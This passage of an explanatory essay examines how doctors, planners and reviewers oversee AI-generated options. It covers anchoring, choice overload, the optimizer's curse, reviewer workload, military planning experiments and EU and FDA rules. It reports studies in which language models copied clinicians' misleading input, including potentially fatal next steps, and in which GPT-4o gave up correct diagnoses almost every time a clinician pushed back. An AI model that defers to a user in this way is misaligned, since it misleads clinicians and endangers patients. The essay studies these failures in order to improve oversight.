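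When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the group shown the list and the group shown the reasoning did about equally well (95.8% and 94.0%). But that comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured reasoning. The list format was probably worse, but by a smaller margin than in the main figures.

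The AI's reasoning made little difference in Chengdu, but physicians there read it after they had seen a list of ten diagnoses and revised their answers. The radiologists read the reasoning instead of a list. Reasons may help a doctor judge one diagnosis without undoing the effect of a list she has already read.

### Who should answer first

Trials have found little support for having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, though this is an obvious remedy for anchoring.

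In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 general practitioners in England diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking questions. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything. Another group first gave a diagnosis and then saw the diagnoses their questions hadn't yet ruled out. Accuracy was 69% with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% with no list, and only the early list was reliably better than none.

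A doctor's own first idea can also anchor her. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians formed a few hypotheses within seconds, and those hypotheses determined what they asked and how they interpreted the answers. If a doctor sees a list only after reaching her own conclusion, as doctors did with AMIE's lists, she weighs the list against that conclusion.

The lists in the English trial always included the right diagnosis, though, so the trial measured the benefit of an early list but not its main risk. The entries also appeared in random order, so no diagnosis had the advantage of being ranked first.

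Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians see a language model's analysis before or after giving their own. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions for working with doctors. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and could then revise them.

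Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revision. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. The physicians who answered first had scored 75% before they consulted the AI, so the AI helped in either order. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

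The AI scored about 87% by itself, so a physician who just accepted its answers would have done well on cases like these. The trial therefore can't show much about whether committing to an answer first protects physicians when the AI is wrong.

The two groups also differed in what the AI received. Physicians who answered first had to paste in their answers, so the AI's analysis was no longer independent of theirs. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received those diagnoses first and in 3% when it had not. The physicians who committed first may therefore have received a less useful second opinion.

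### When the doctor's list changes the AI's

Several members of the same team then studied this influence on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett et al., 2026). The study used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each variant analysed every case 20 times with no outside opinion, 20 times with an expert's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and 20 times with a misleading version of them. The models were instructed to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

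The models' lists became more like the expert clinician's anyway. When the models worked alone, 65.8% of their lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's, and this rose to 93.5% after they received the expert's list. For next steps, the share with at least three in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

The expert's list always included the right diagnosis, and the models included that diagnosis 20.4 points more often on average when the list was in the prompt. Lopez and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better reasoning and how much from copying. Copying is of little use to a doctor who has already written down the right diagnosis.

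For the misleading version, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might choose. On average, the models then included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. The drop varied widely. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. In all, 14 of the 21 variants became significantly less likely to supply the right diagnosis when the doctor had missed it, which is when she most needs an independent opinion.

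This is why agreement between the two lists is weak evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that her patient has lupus. A system that knows nothing of her suspicion lists lupus for 80% of such patients who have the disease and 20% of those who don't. If it lists lupus for this patient, the probability rises from 50% to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 80%.

Now suppose she mentions lupus in her request, and the system then lists it for 95% of patients who have it and 75% of those who don't. The same agreement raises the probability only to

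0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75) = 56%.

She can't see this difference in the output, because the word "lupus" looks the same in both cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 97% of the physicians who had given the AI their answers said its recommendations made them more confident in their own list. Some of that confidence probably came from reading their own ideas in the AI's words.

Lopez and colleagues also tested a filter for harmful next steps. Clinicians had rated the misleading steps by how badly each could hurt the patient, from mild harm to death. The filter keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the 20 analyses of a case. It reduced the share of misleading steps that the models repeated from 54.6% to 23.0% for those that could cause moderate harm, and from 32.1% to 5.3% for those that could kill.

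The filter also removed good advice. When the models received the expert's next steps, the filter kept 73.1% of the helpful ones and discarded 20.5%. The models presumably never repeated the remaining 6.4%.

The benefit in ordinary use would be smaller than these figures suggest, because the percentages before filtering count a harmful step if it appeared in any of the 20 analyses, while a doctor who asks once sees only one. Voting also can't remove an error that the model copies nearly every time, since all 20 analyses start from the same misleading list. After filtering, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

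Lopez and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on three models by adding a statement to the prompt that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, the misleading list had reduced how often the model included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the statement closed that gap. It also preserved the benefit of the expert's list. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the steps that could cause severe harm or death, so the statement alone would not make its advice safe.

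Models differ in how readily they change an answer when a doctor disagrees. In a further experiment, the simulated clinician argued for a different diagnosis after the model had chosen one. GPT-4o switched every time when the clinician was right, but it switched 97% of the time when its own answer was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. A doctor can therefore learn almost nothing from its agreement after she has argued with it. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 gave up a right answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a correction only 26% to 28% of the time. A doctor with information that the model lacks would have trouble correcting it.

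For models that readily agree with the clinician, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list before telling it what she thinks. She can still write down her own diagnoses first, as long as she keeps them to herself until both lists are finished. This is harder when the AI is part of the medical records system, because the record often contains her working diagnosis. Yu and colleagues removed such diagnoses from the Chengdu records before giving the records to the models, and a hospital that wanted an independent list would have to do the same for every patient.

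## When more options make the choice worse

Even a hospital that keeps the two lists independent has to decide how many diagnoses the AI should offer. A longer list may cover more cases, but a listed diagnosis helps the patient only if the doctor picks it. Let R(n) be the coverage of a list of n options, and D(n) the chance that the overseer picks the right option when it is on the list. The chance of a right decision from the list is then

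R(n) × D(n).

In an example with invented numbers, a list grows from three options to ten. R rises from 0.70 to 0.85, but D falls from 0.90 to 0.70 because the doctor has more to read and more plausible wrong answers to choose from. Right decisions fall from 63% to 59.5%. The longer list would do better only if D stayed above 0.74 (0.63 divided by 0.85).

A longer list of options may not be worth its cost even if it leads to more right decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth $10,000 and the longer list raises the chance of making one by two percentage points, a gain of $200 per case. If the list has seven more options, and each costs an average of $30 in checking time and harm from false leads, the extra cost is $210 and the hospital loses $10 per case.

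The rule also leaves out cases that the doctor solves without the list. If she has a 30% chance of finding a diagnosis that the list omits, then in the example she is right in 72% of cases with the short list and 64% with the long one. The gap widens because, even with the short list, she would have solved some of the extra cases that the long list covers.

Developers can estimate R by running a system on old cases. The last few entries in AMIE's lists added almost nothing to coverage, so any fall in D would make them harmful. D is harder to measure because it requires testing people on realistic cases with lists of different lengths.

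### Jam and chocolate

Psychologists call it choice overload when a larger set of options leaves people less able to choose or less happy with their choice. In the best-known study, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another of their experiments, people enjoyed choosing from 30 chocolates more than from six, but found it more frustrating and were less satisfied with what they chose.

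Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments in a meta-analysis. The average effect was close to zero, even when they left out their own experiments. Individual results varied widely, though, so more options may still cause overload in some situations and help in others.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that a larger set of options is more likely to cause overload when the decision is difficult, the options are complex, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. Once the analysis took these conditions into account, the overall effect of a larger set was significant.

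An officer who has an hour to choose between ten workable AI-drafted plans may face all four conditions. A doctor with a list of possible diagnoses knows she wants the correct one, so research on shoppers may overstate the problem for her. But she may have to defend her decision later. According to The Psychologist, Scheibehenne and colleagues tested several possible causes of overload in 2009, including cultural differences and a habit of looking for the perfect option, and found that only the need to justify one's choice made overload worse.

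Most of this research can't show whether D falls, because it studies choices with no right answer, such as which jam to buy. Chernev and colleagues found that four measures of overload work equally well: satisfaction or confidence, regret, the likelihood of switching to another option, and *choice deferral*. Deferral means putting off a decision or keeping to the default because the options are hard to compare. It is the closest of the four to D, since a doctor who keeps to the default when the right treatment is on the list has failed to pick it.

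People can defer a choice without being confused by it. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) models someone who must put effort into examining each option, has little idea what any of them is worth, and wants to limit the worst regret she might feel. As the list grows, she becomes more likely to spend her effort on the wrong options, so she becomes less willing to search at all. The problem is worst when the options look alike and she has no obvious place to start, but a recommendation can get her searching again.

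*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) similarly recommends avoiding too many options, putting the most likely one first and highlighting the differences between similar ones. But a recommended option can also anchor people's judgment, as the first of GPT-4's five diagnoses seems to have done with the radiologists.

### An extra drug for the same patient

The most influential evidence of deferral among doctors comes from Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*. They mailed a survey about a patient with osteoarthritis to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 replied. The default was to refer the patient to a surgeon without prescribing a new drug. When the physicians could also prescribe one particular drug, 72% did so, but when they could choose between two drugs, only 53% prescribed either.

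A physician who thinks the first drug is better than nothing has no reason to change her mind when a second becomes available. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some physicians found it hard to decide between the two drugs and so prescribed neither. They saw similar shifts among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery, and among legislators deciding about hospital closures. But Stanford University News Service quoted them as calling such effects "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

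Other researchers have not reproduced the result. In his 2001 dissertation, *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave the osteoarthritis case to 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and two. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) then found the opposite of the 1995 result in a larger randomised trial, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. They gave 402 US physicians an updated version of the osteoarthritis case and a new case in which a patient with back pain asks for more of an opioid and an alert suggests an anti-inflammatory drug instead.

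| Case | Chose an alternative when offered one | Chose an alternative when offered two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

In the back pain case, 55.2% of physicians who saw two alternatives chose one of them, compared with 58.8% of those who saw three and 55.2% of those who saw four. The benefit therefore came entirely from the second alternative. If the physicians had picked at random, the share would have risen from 67% to 75% to 80%. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the anti-inflammatories together, and that several options of one kind may have looked like an implied recommendation.

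The trial is the best available evidence on whether extra alternatives make doctors stick with the default, and it suggests that adding up to four does not. *More options, more action* (Collins, 2025), a short article by one of the trial's researchers, reports that the 1995 paper has been cited 622 times, so the older conclusion may continue to influence the design of medical software for some time.

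But we can learn little about D from the trial, because Altinger and colleagues deliberately chose drugs with similar risks and benefits and told the physicians that there was no single right answer. A physician who wanted to avoid the opioid could choose any drug on the list without losing much. A list of ten diagnoses is different because nine of them are usually wrong.

### Experiments with AI-generated options

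Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the length of an AI-generated list and check whether people choose correctly. One uses a simulated wildfire and limits the actions people can choose from. It is covered later, alongside other ways to shorten a list.

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, come close to a direct test. They asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists, to choose the best AI-generated drone for each of three jobs. One job came with two designs, one with eight and one with 16. The researchers identified the best design with a flight simulator and a formula that gave equal weight to hover time, cost and two measures of lift. The best design was always on the list, so coverage was 100% and the share of students who chose it directly measures D.

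Students did worse with eight or 16 designs than with two, whether they saw pictures, performance figures or both. With figures alone, nearly everyone chose the better of two designs, but only 66 of the 156 (42%) chose the best of 16. Some decline is unavoidable, since a random guess is right half the time with two designs and 6% of the time with 16. The 16-design task may also have been harder for other reasons. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the result, because the order in which students saw the sets of eight and 16 made no significant difference.

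Accuracy is also a harsh measure here. A student who picks the second-best of 16 drones may end up with a better drone than one who picks the best of two, but the study counts the second-best pick as an error. This matters less for diagnosis, where the second most likely disease is usually wrong.

Extra information about each design didn't always help. When the students saw pictures as well as figures, 55 of them abandoned the better of the two designs for one that looked more conventional. Xu, Martelaro and McComb recommend showing fewer options at a time and cite research that puts the limit of working memory at around seven items. They tested only two, eight and 16 options, so their results can't confirm a limit of seven.

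In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) varied the number of AI advisers rather than options. Their 260 participants in Japan each answered 50 yes-or-no questions alone, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then revised each answer after advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right exactly 70% of the time.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five were not significantly better than one on any task. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

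The results also depended on how much the advisers agreed. Participants improved on all three tasks when five advisers split four to one, but didn't improve significantly on any when the split was three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the second result to confusion. A three-to-two split is also weak evidence for either answer, so even someone who wasn't confused would gain little from it.

Disagreement among advisers also had a benefit. On the income task, some participants answered correctly at first and then saw that most of their three advisers were wrong. They kept their answer 60% of the time when one adviser dissented, but only 21% of the time when all three were wrong. Seeing an alternative can therefore help people keep their own judgement. The radiologists' results suggest that lower-ranked alternatives from a single AI don't have the same effect.

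Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with a brief explanation of each, for the questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%. The model's top answer was right 37.7% of the time, so people did about as well as if they had always taken it.

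Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The second answer can't have raised D much when the model was wrong, although a list should be most useful then. The study had no group that saw one answer or five, so it can't show whether two is a good number.

### The optimizer's curse

A long list of options can mislead an overseer even when she has plenty of time and isn't confused. Suppose she estimates the value of every option without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that she should expect to be disappointed, because the option that looks best is often one she has overestimated.

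The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. Their estimates then differ only because of error, so the option with the most favorable error gets the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the winner is overrated by an average amount that depends only on the number of options and the standard deviation of the errors (their typical size).

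| Number of equally good options | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

Options don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

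Vₐ − μₐ ≥ Vₐ − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the second because a has the highest estimate. The last term is the error in the estimate for b. Since b is the best option whatever the estimates are, that error averages zero. The first term, the amount by which a is overrated, therefore can't average less than zero.

The curse is most harmful when the overseer compares the winner with something she already has. Suppose an AI system drafts new plans for scheduling a clinic's staff. Each would really save $50,000 a year, and her estimates of the savings have a standard deviation of $10,000. On average, the best-looking of three plans appears to save $58,500, and the best-looking of 30 appears to save $70,400. She knows from experience that the clinic's current plan saves $60,000, so she should keep it. But the chance that at least one new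 plan appears better is 40% with three plans, 82% with ten and over 99% with 30, just as repeated tests make a false positive more likely. If she keeps the current plan because evaluating 30 others is too much trouble, she makes the right decision.

Real differences between options reduce the overrating. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart. According to their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average and is truly the best 73% of the time. The original paper gave the overrating as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

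Shared errors also reduce the overrating. If the overseer relies on one wrong figure for the clinic's overtime costs, every plan may look $10,000 better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overrating in the table shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the best of ten equally good options is overrated by 1.09 standard deviations instead of 1.54. AI-drafted plans may well share many errors, especially if the same system also scores them. But a shared error that makes every new plan look better is just as misleading when she compares the winner with the current plan.

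### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what the overseer already knows about options of that kind. In the simplest case, she moves each estimate towards the average:

adjusted value = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the options' true values and σ is that of the errors. If the plans' true values vary as much as her errors do, w is one half, and with an average of $50,000, an estimate of $70,000 shrinks to $60,000. If all the plans are equally good, τ is zero, every estimate shrinks to $50,000, and she keeps the current plan.

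When all the estimates are equally uncertain, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged. She can still use the shrunken estimates to judge how much to expect from the top option and whether that beats the default. When some estimates are less certain than others, shrinking can also change which option ranks first.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labelled with an estimate of how many. One box is labelled 50, and that estimate is almost exact. The other nine estimates could be off by up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually contains 45 coins, so the best choice is the box labelled 50. Shrinking the estimates would have lowered the 60 a lot and the 50 very little.

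But the overseer needs to know the average and both standard deviations. Someone who runs many similar experiments can estimate these from past results, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) presents a method for that situation. A manager looking at AI-drafted plans for the first time has no such record. If she guesses too low an average, she may reject an exceptional plan.

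Ben-Haim describes an alternative that doesn't need an average. The overseer sets the lowest result she can accept and chooses the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most, relative to its usual error, and still meet it. For each option she calculates

(estimate − lowest acceptable result) / typical error.

If she needs to save at least $40,000, a plan with an estimate of $70,000 and a typical error of $20,000 scores 1.5. A plan with an estimate of $60,000 and a typical error of $5,000 scores 4, so she chooses it. She still has to judge how uncertain each estimate is, and the method favours safe plans over ones with a small chance of a much larger saving.

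### When a longer list finds something better

The optimizer's curse makes the winner look better than it is, but the winner can still be better than anything on a shorter list. If options really differ in quality, a larger set is more likely to include an excellent one. With independent normal errors and true values that also follow a normal distribution, the winner's true value exceeds the average by

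m(n) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²),

where m(n) is the figure for n options in the table of overrating (0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, and so on). This value keeps rising as the list grows, although each extra option adds less. If the options don't differ at all, τ is zero and extra options add nothing.

The formula assumes that the overseer judges the thirtieth option as carefully as the first. That may be true if a computer does the checking, but a person usually has a fixed amount of time. Suppose she divides it equally among the options, and the variance of her errors (σ²) doubles when the time per option halves. The table compares this case with one where her accuracy stays constant. In both, the variance of her errors with three options equals the variance of the options' true values. The table's entries are in standard deviations of true quality above the average option.

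| Number of options | True value of the winner, same time for each option | True value of the winner, same total time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.43 |

If she spends the same time on each option, more options are always better, at least if we ignore the extra time they take. If her total time is fixed, she does best with about eight options and does worse with 100 than with three. This happens even without anxiety, confusion or regret, because her judgement of each option becomes less reliable faster than the list improves. The exact numbers depend on the invented starting point.

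She can do better by dividing her time unequally. A quick look may be enough to rule out most of 30 plans, which leaves more time for the few that seem best. If she then makes a fresh estimate of the finalist from new evidence, such as a trial week in one department, the optimizer's curse doesn't affect that estimate, because she didn't use it to pick the plan. The weakness of this approach is that the quick look may eliminate the best plan.

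## The workload that human oversight assumes

A clinic manager with 30 staffing plans can decide how to divide her time among them. Most overseers instead face a stream of decisions, and the next one arrives whether or not they have finished the last, so keeping up depends on their review capacity.

A simple ratio compares the work with the time available for it:

load = (decisions per hour × options per decision × minutes per option) / reviewer minutes available per hour.

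Suppose a senior doctor supervises a group of clinics. She receives six cases an hour, each with a list of AI-suggested treatments, and needs two minutes to judge each treatment. With three treatments per case, she has 36 minutes of work per hour, a load of 0.6. With five, she has 60 minutes, a load of 1. With ten, she would have 120 minutes, enough to fully occupy two doctors.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the same limit with the inequality V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time per item and C is the reviewer time available. Naito divides L into three parts: working out what kind of statement the AI has made (such as a fact, an inference or an opinion), judging it, and acting on the result. More accurate AI may reduce the effort of judging, but someone still has to act on every output that passes. For example, better bug reports gave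 curl's maintainers more flaws to fix.

### Why waits grow before the limit

The doctor runs into trouble well before her load reaches 1, because cases don't arrive at even intervals. She may have a quiet quarter of an hour and then four cases at once, and she can't save the quiet minutes for later. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a formula for the average time a case waits before she starts on it:

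wait = minutes per case × load / (1 − load).

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that the time per case varies widely (technically, that it follows an exponential distribution).

| Treatments per case | Average minutes per case | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 32 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 1.0 | Grows without limit |

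The fourth treatment adds two minutes of checking and 23 minutes of waiting to each case. If every case took the same time, the waits would be half as long, but they would still grow without limit as the load approached 1. The doctor's free time, 40% of the hour, keeps the waits short, but a manager may see it as room for longer lists.

### What gives way

If the doctor can't work longer hours, she can let non-emergency cases wait, read only the first few options, or check each option less carefully. If she reads only the first three of ten treatments, she has in effect shortened the list herself, although it will appear from the record that she considered all ten.

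Less careful checking is harder to notice because it may look like higher productivity. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, a smaller share of which are valid.

An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch may not notice when they miss more. If V is the number of outputs, p is the share that contain an error and d is the share of those errors that reviewers detect, they catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). Suppose 5% of 1,000 outputs contain an error and reviewers detect 80% of them. They catch 40 and miss 10. If the volume doubles and the detection rate halves to 40%, they still catch 40 but miss 60.

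Hiring more reviewers delays overload but doesn't prevent it if their workload keeps compounding. Naito shows that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once delays overload by only 2.6 years. He applies this to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents, court filings and academic papers. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the jump to AI drafting. Naito calls his constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, so the exact delays matter less than the comparison between hiring more reviewers and slowing the growth of their work.

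He leaves out diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the number of patients limits the volume. That reasoning holds for the number of cases, but a hospital that switches from three suggested diagnoses to ten can more than triple the checking per case overnight. The hospital can plan for this single jump in a way that a patent office can't plan for years of compound growth.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

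In the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams have about two weeks to build planning tools, which military staff then try on simulated battle problems. DASH-2, in 2025, focused on matching aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

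The Air Force's own account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour. One person would need 50 hours to read 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each. Neither account reports that anyone had to read them all, and many of the 300 or so solutions per problem were presumably variants of each other. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, presented the volume as an advantage because commanders could carry out several attacks at once.

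The example of software producing ten plans in eight seconds gives a more realistic picture of an overseer's work. An officer who wants to finish in the 16 minutes that the human staff took has about 95 seconds to check each plan, or more than five minutes each if she checks only three. She keeps much of the time the software saved only if she can check quickly or stop before checking all ten.

Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather, and that a person would have to confirm that plans were viable "for the foreseeable future". An officer can't spot such an error in 95 seconds unless she knows the sensors well. Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance, which is consistent with Claude's account if the human plans had about as many faults.

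In DASH-3, in September 2025, people from the US, Canadian and British forces worked on a wider range of problems, including a damaged home base and a disabled navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best AI system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The AI systems took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes.

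Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, but the company behind the best system had already reformatted all of its data for the software to use. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

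The 97% also comes from the best of several systems, so some of it may be luck, just as the best-looking of many plans tends to disappoint. The experiment also didn't fully test the kind of fault the general had described, because the simulation couldn't include weather properly. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The best system might have chosen the right sensor for bad weather, but the 97% is weak evidence that it would.

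*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, September 2026) reports on a later round in the series, which tested joint battle management by the Air Force and the Space Force.

### Ten plans at 70% and 97% validity

In DASH-2, one system's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. If each plan on a list of ten has a 70% chance of being valid and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten are valid is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If each plan has a 97% chance, it is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

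An officer usually needs only one sound plan. If 70% of plans are valid, a list of ten almost certainly contains a sound one, but a plan she picks without checking has a 30% chance of being faulty. If she checks plans one at a time and stops at the first sound one, she will check 1.4 plans on average at 70% validity and 1.03 at 97%, so she does not need ten plans to find one that works. The other plans help only if some sound plans are much better than others, or if she wants a spare in case the situation changes. Ohlund gives the second reason, saying that the software explores many plans so that "options remain open as the situation develops".

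The faults probably weren't independent. Henley reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of that system's faults had a common cause. In the extreme case, if a fault always affected the whole list, all ten plans would be sound 70% of the time and all ten would be faulty the other 30%, so extra plans would give no protection. The officer would still save time, because once she found the fault in one plan she would know to look for it in the others.

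Higher validity makes each check less necessary but also less likely to find a fault. At five minutes per plan, the officer finds a fault about every 17 minutes when 70% of plans are sound, and about every 2.8 hours when 97% are. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. According to Knowledge at Wharton, this expense can lead an organisation to accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. Bastani and Cachon recommend systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

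### What Article 14 requires

The best-known law requiring human oversight, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, does not limit the overseer's workload, though such laws could in principle. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

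The article sets no maximum number of decisions or options and no minimum time for each. The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

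Suppose a hospital gives one radiologist 200 AI-drafted reports an hour, or 18 seconds for each. Article 14 doesn't explicitly prohibit this, but a regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that speed. The article also requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks and context. Such general wording makes sense because the Act covers many kinds of decisions, and a workload limit that suited brain scans would not suit sorting job applications.

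General wording is hard to enforce, however. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector could calculate the load from staffing records and system logs, and a result above 1 would show that overseers can't be checking everything properly. A result below 1 wouldn't prove that they were doing so.

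*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The framework includes available time among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. The paper's example of an oversight plan, for an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, lists the time allocated to review the tool's output. A hospital completing such a plan would at least have to calculate that time.

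They also distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from oversight of the whole system. Without reading every report, a senior radiologist can study a month of results and discover that a tool often misses a certain kind of bleed. The time this takes grows much more slowly than the number of outputs. But this review comes too late for patients whose scans the tool has already misread, so it can't replace checks on individual decisions where one error does serious harm.

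The EU has postponed Article 14, so regulators will not enforce it for some time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Lists and single recommendations in US guidance

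The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does consider the clinician's time, and for several years it also favoured lists over single answers. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules, if the software meets four criteria (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Criterion 3 is that the software supports or provides recommendations, which the FDA takes to exclude software that directs the clinician. Criterion 4 is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

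In 2022 the FDA decided that a list of diagnoses or treatments, ranked or not, meets Criterion 3. A specific diagnosis or a treatment plan for a particular patient does not, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022). The FDA drew this distinction because of automation bias. The agency believes people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*.

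This gave developers a reason to offer more options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 policy seemed to require a list even where a list was impractical. If only one antibiotic made sense, a developer who wanted the exemption might have had to add others that didn't, and a doctor would then have had to rule them out.

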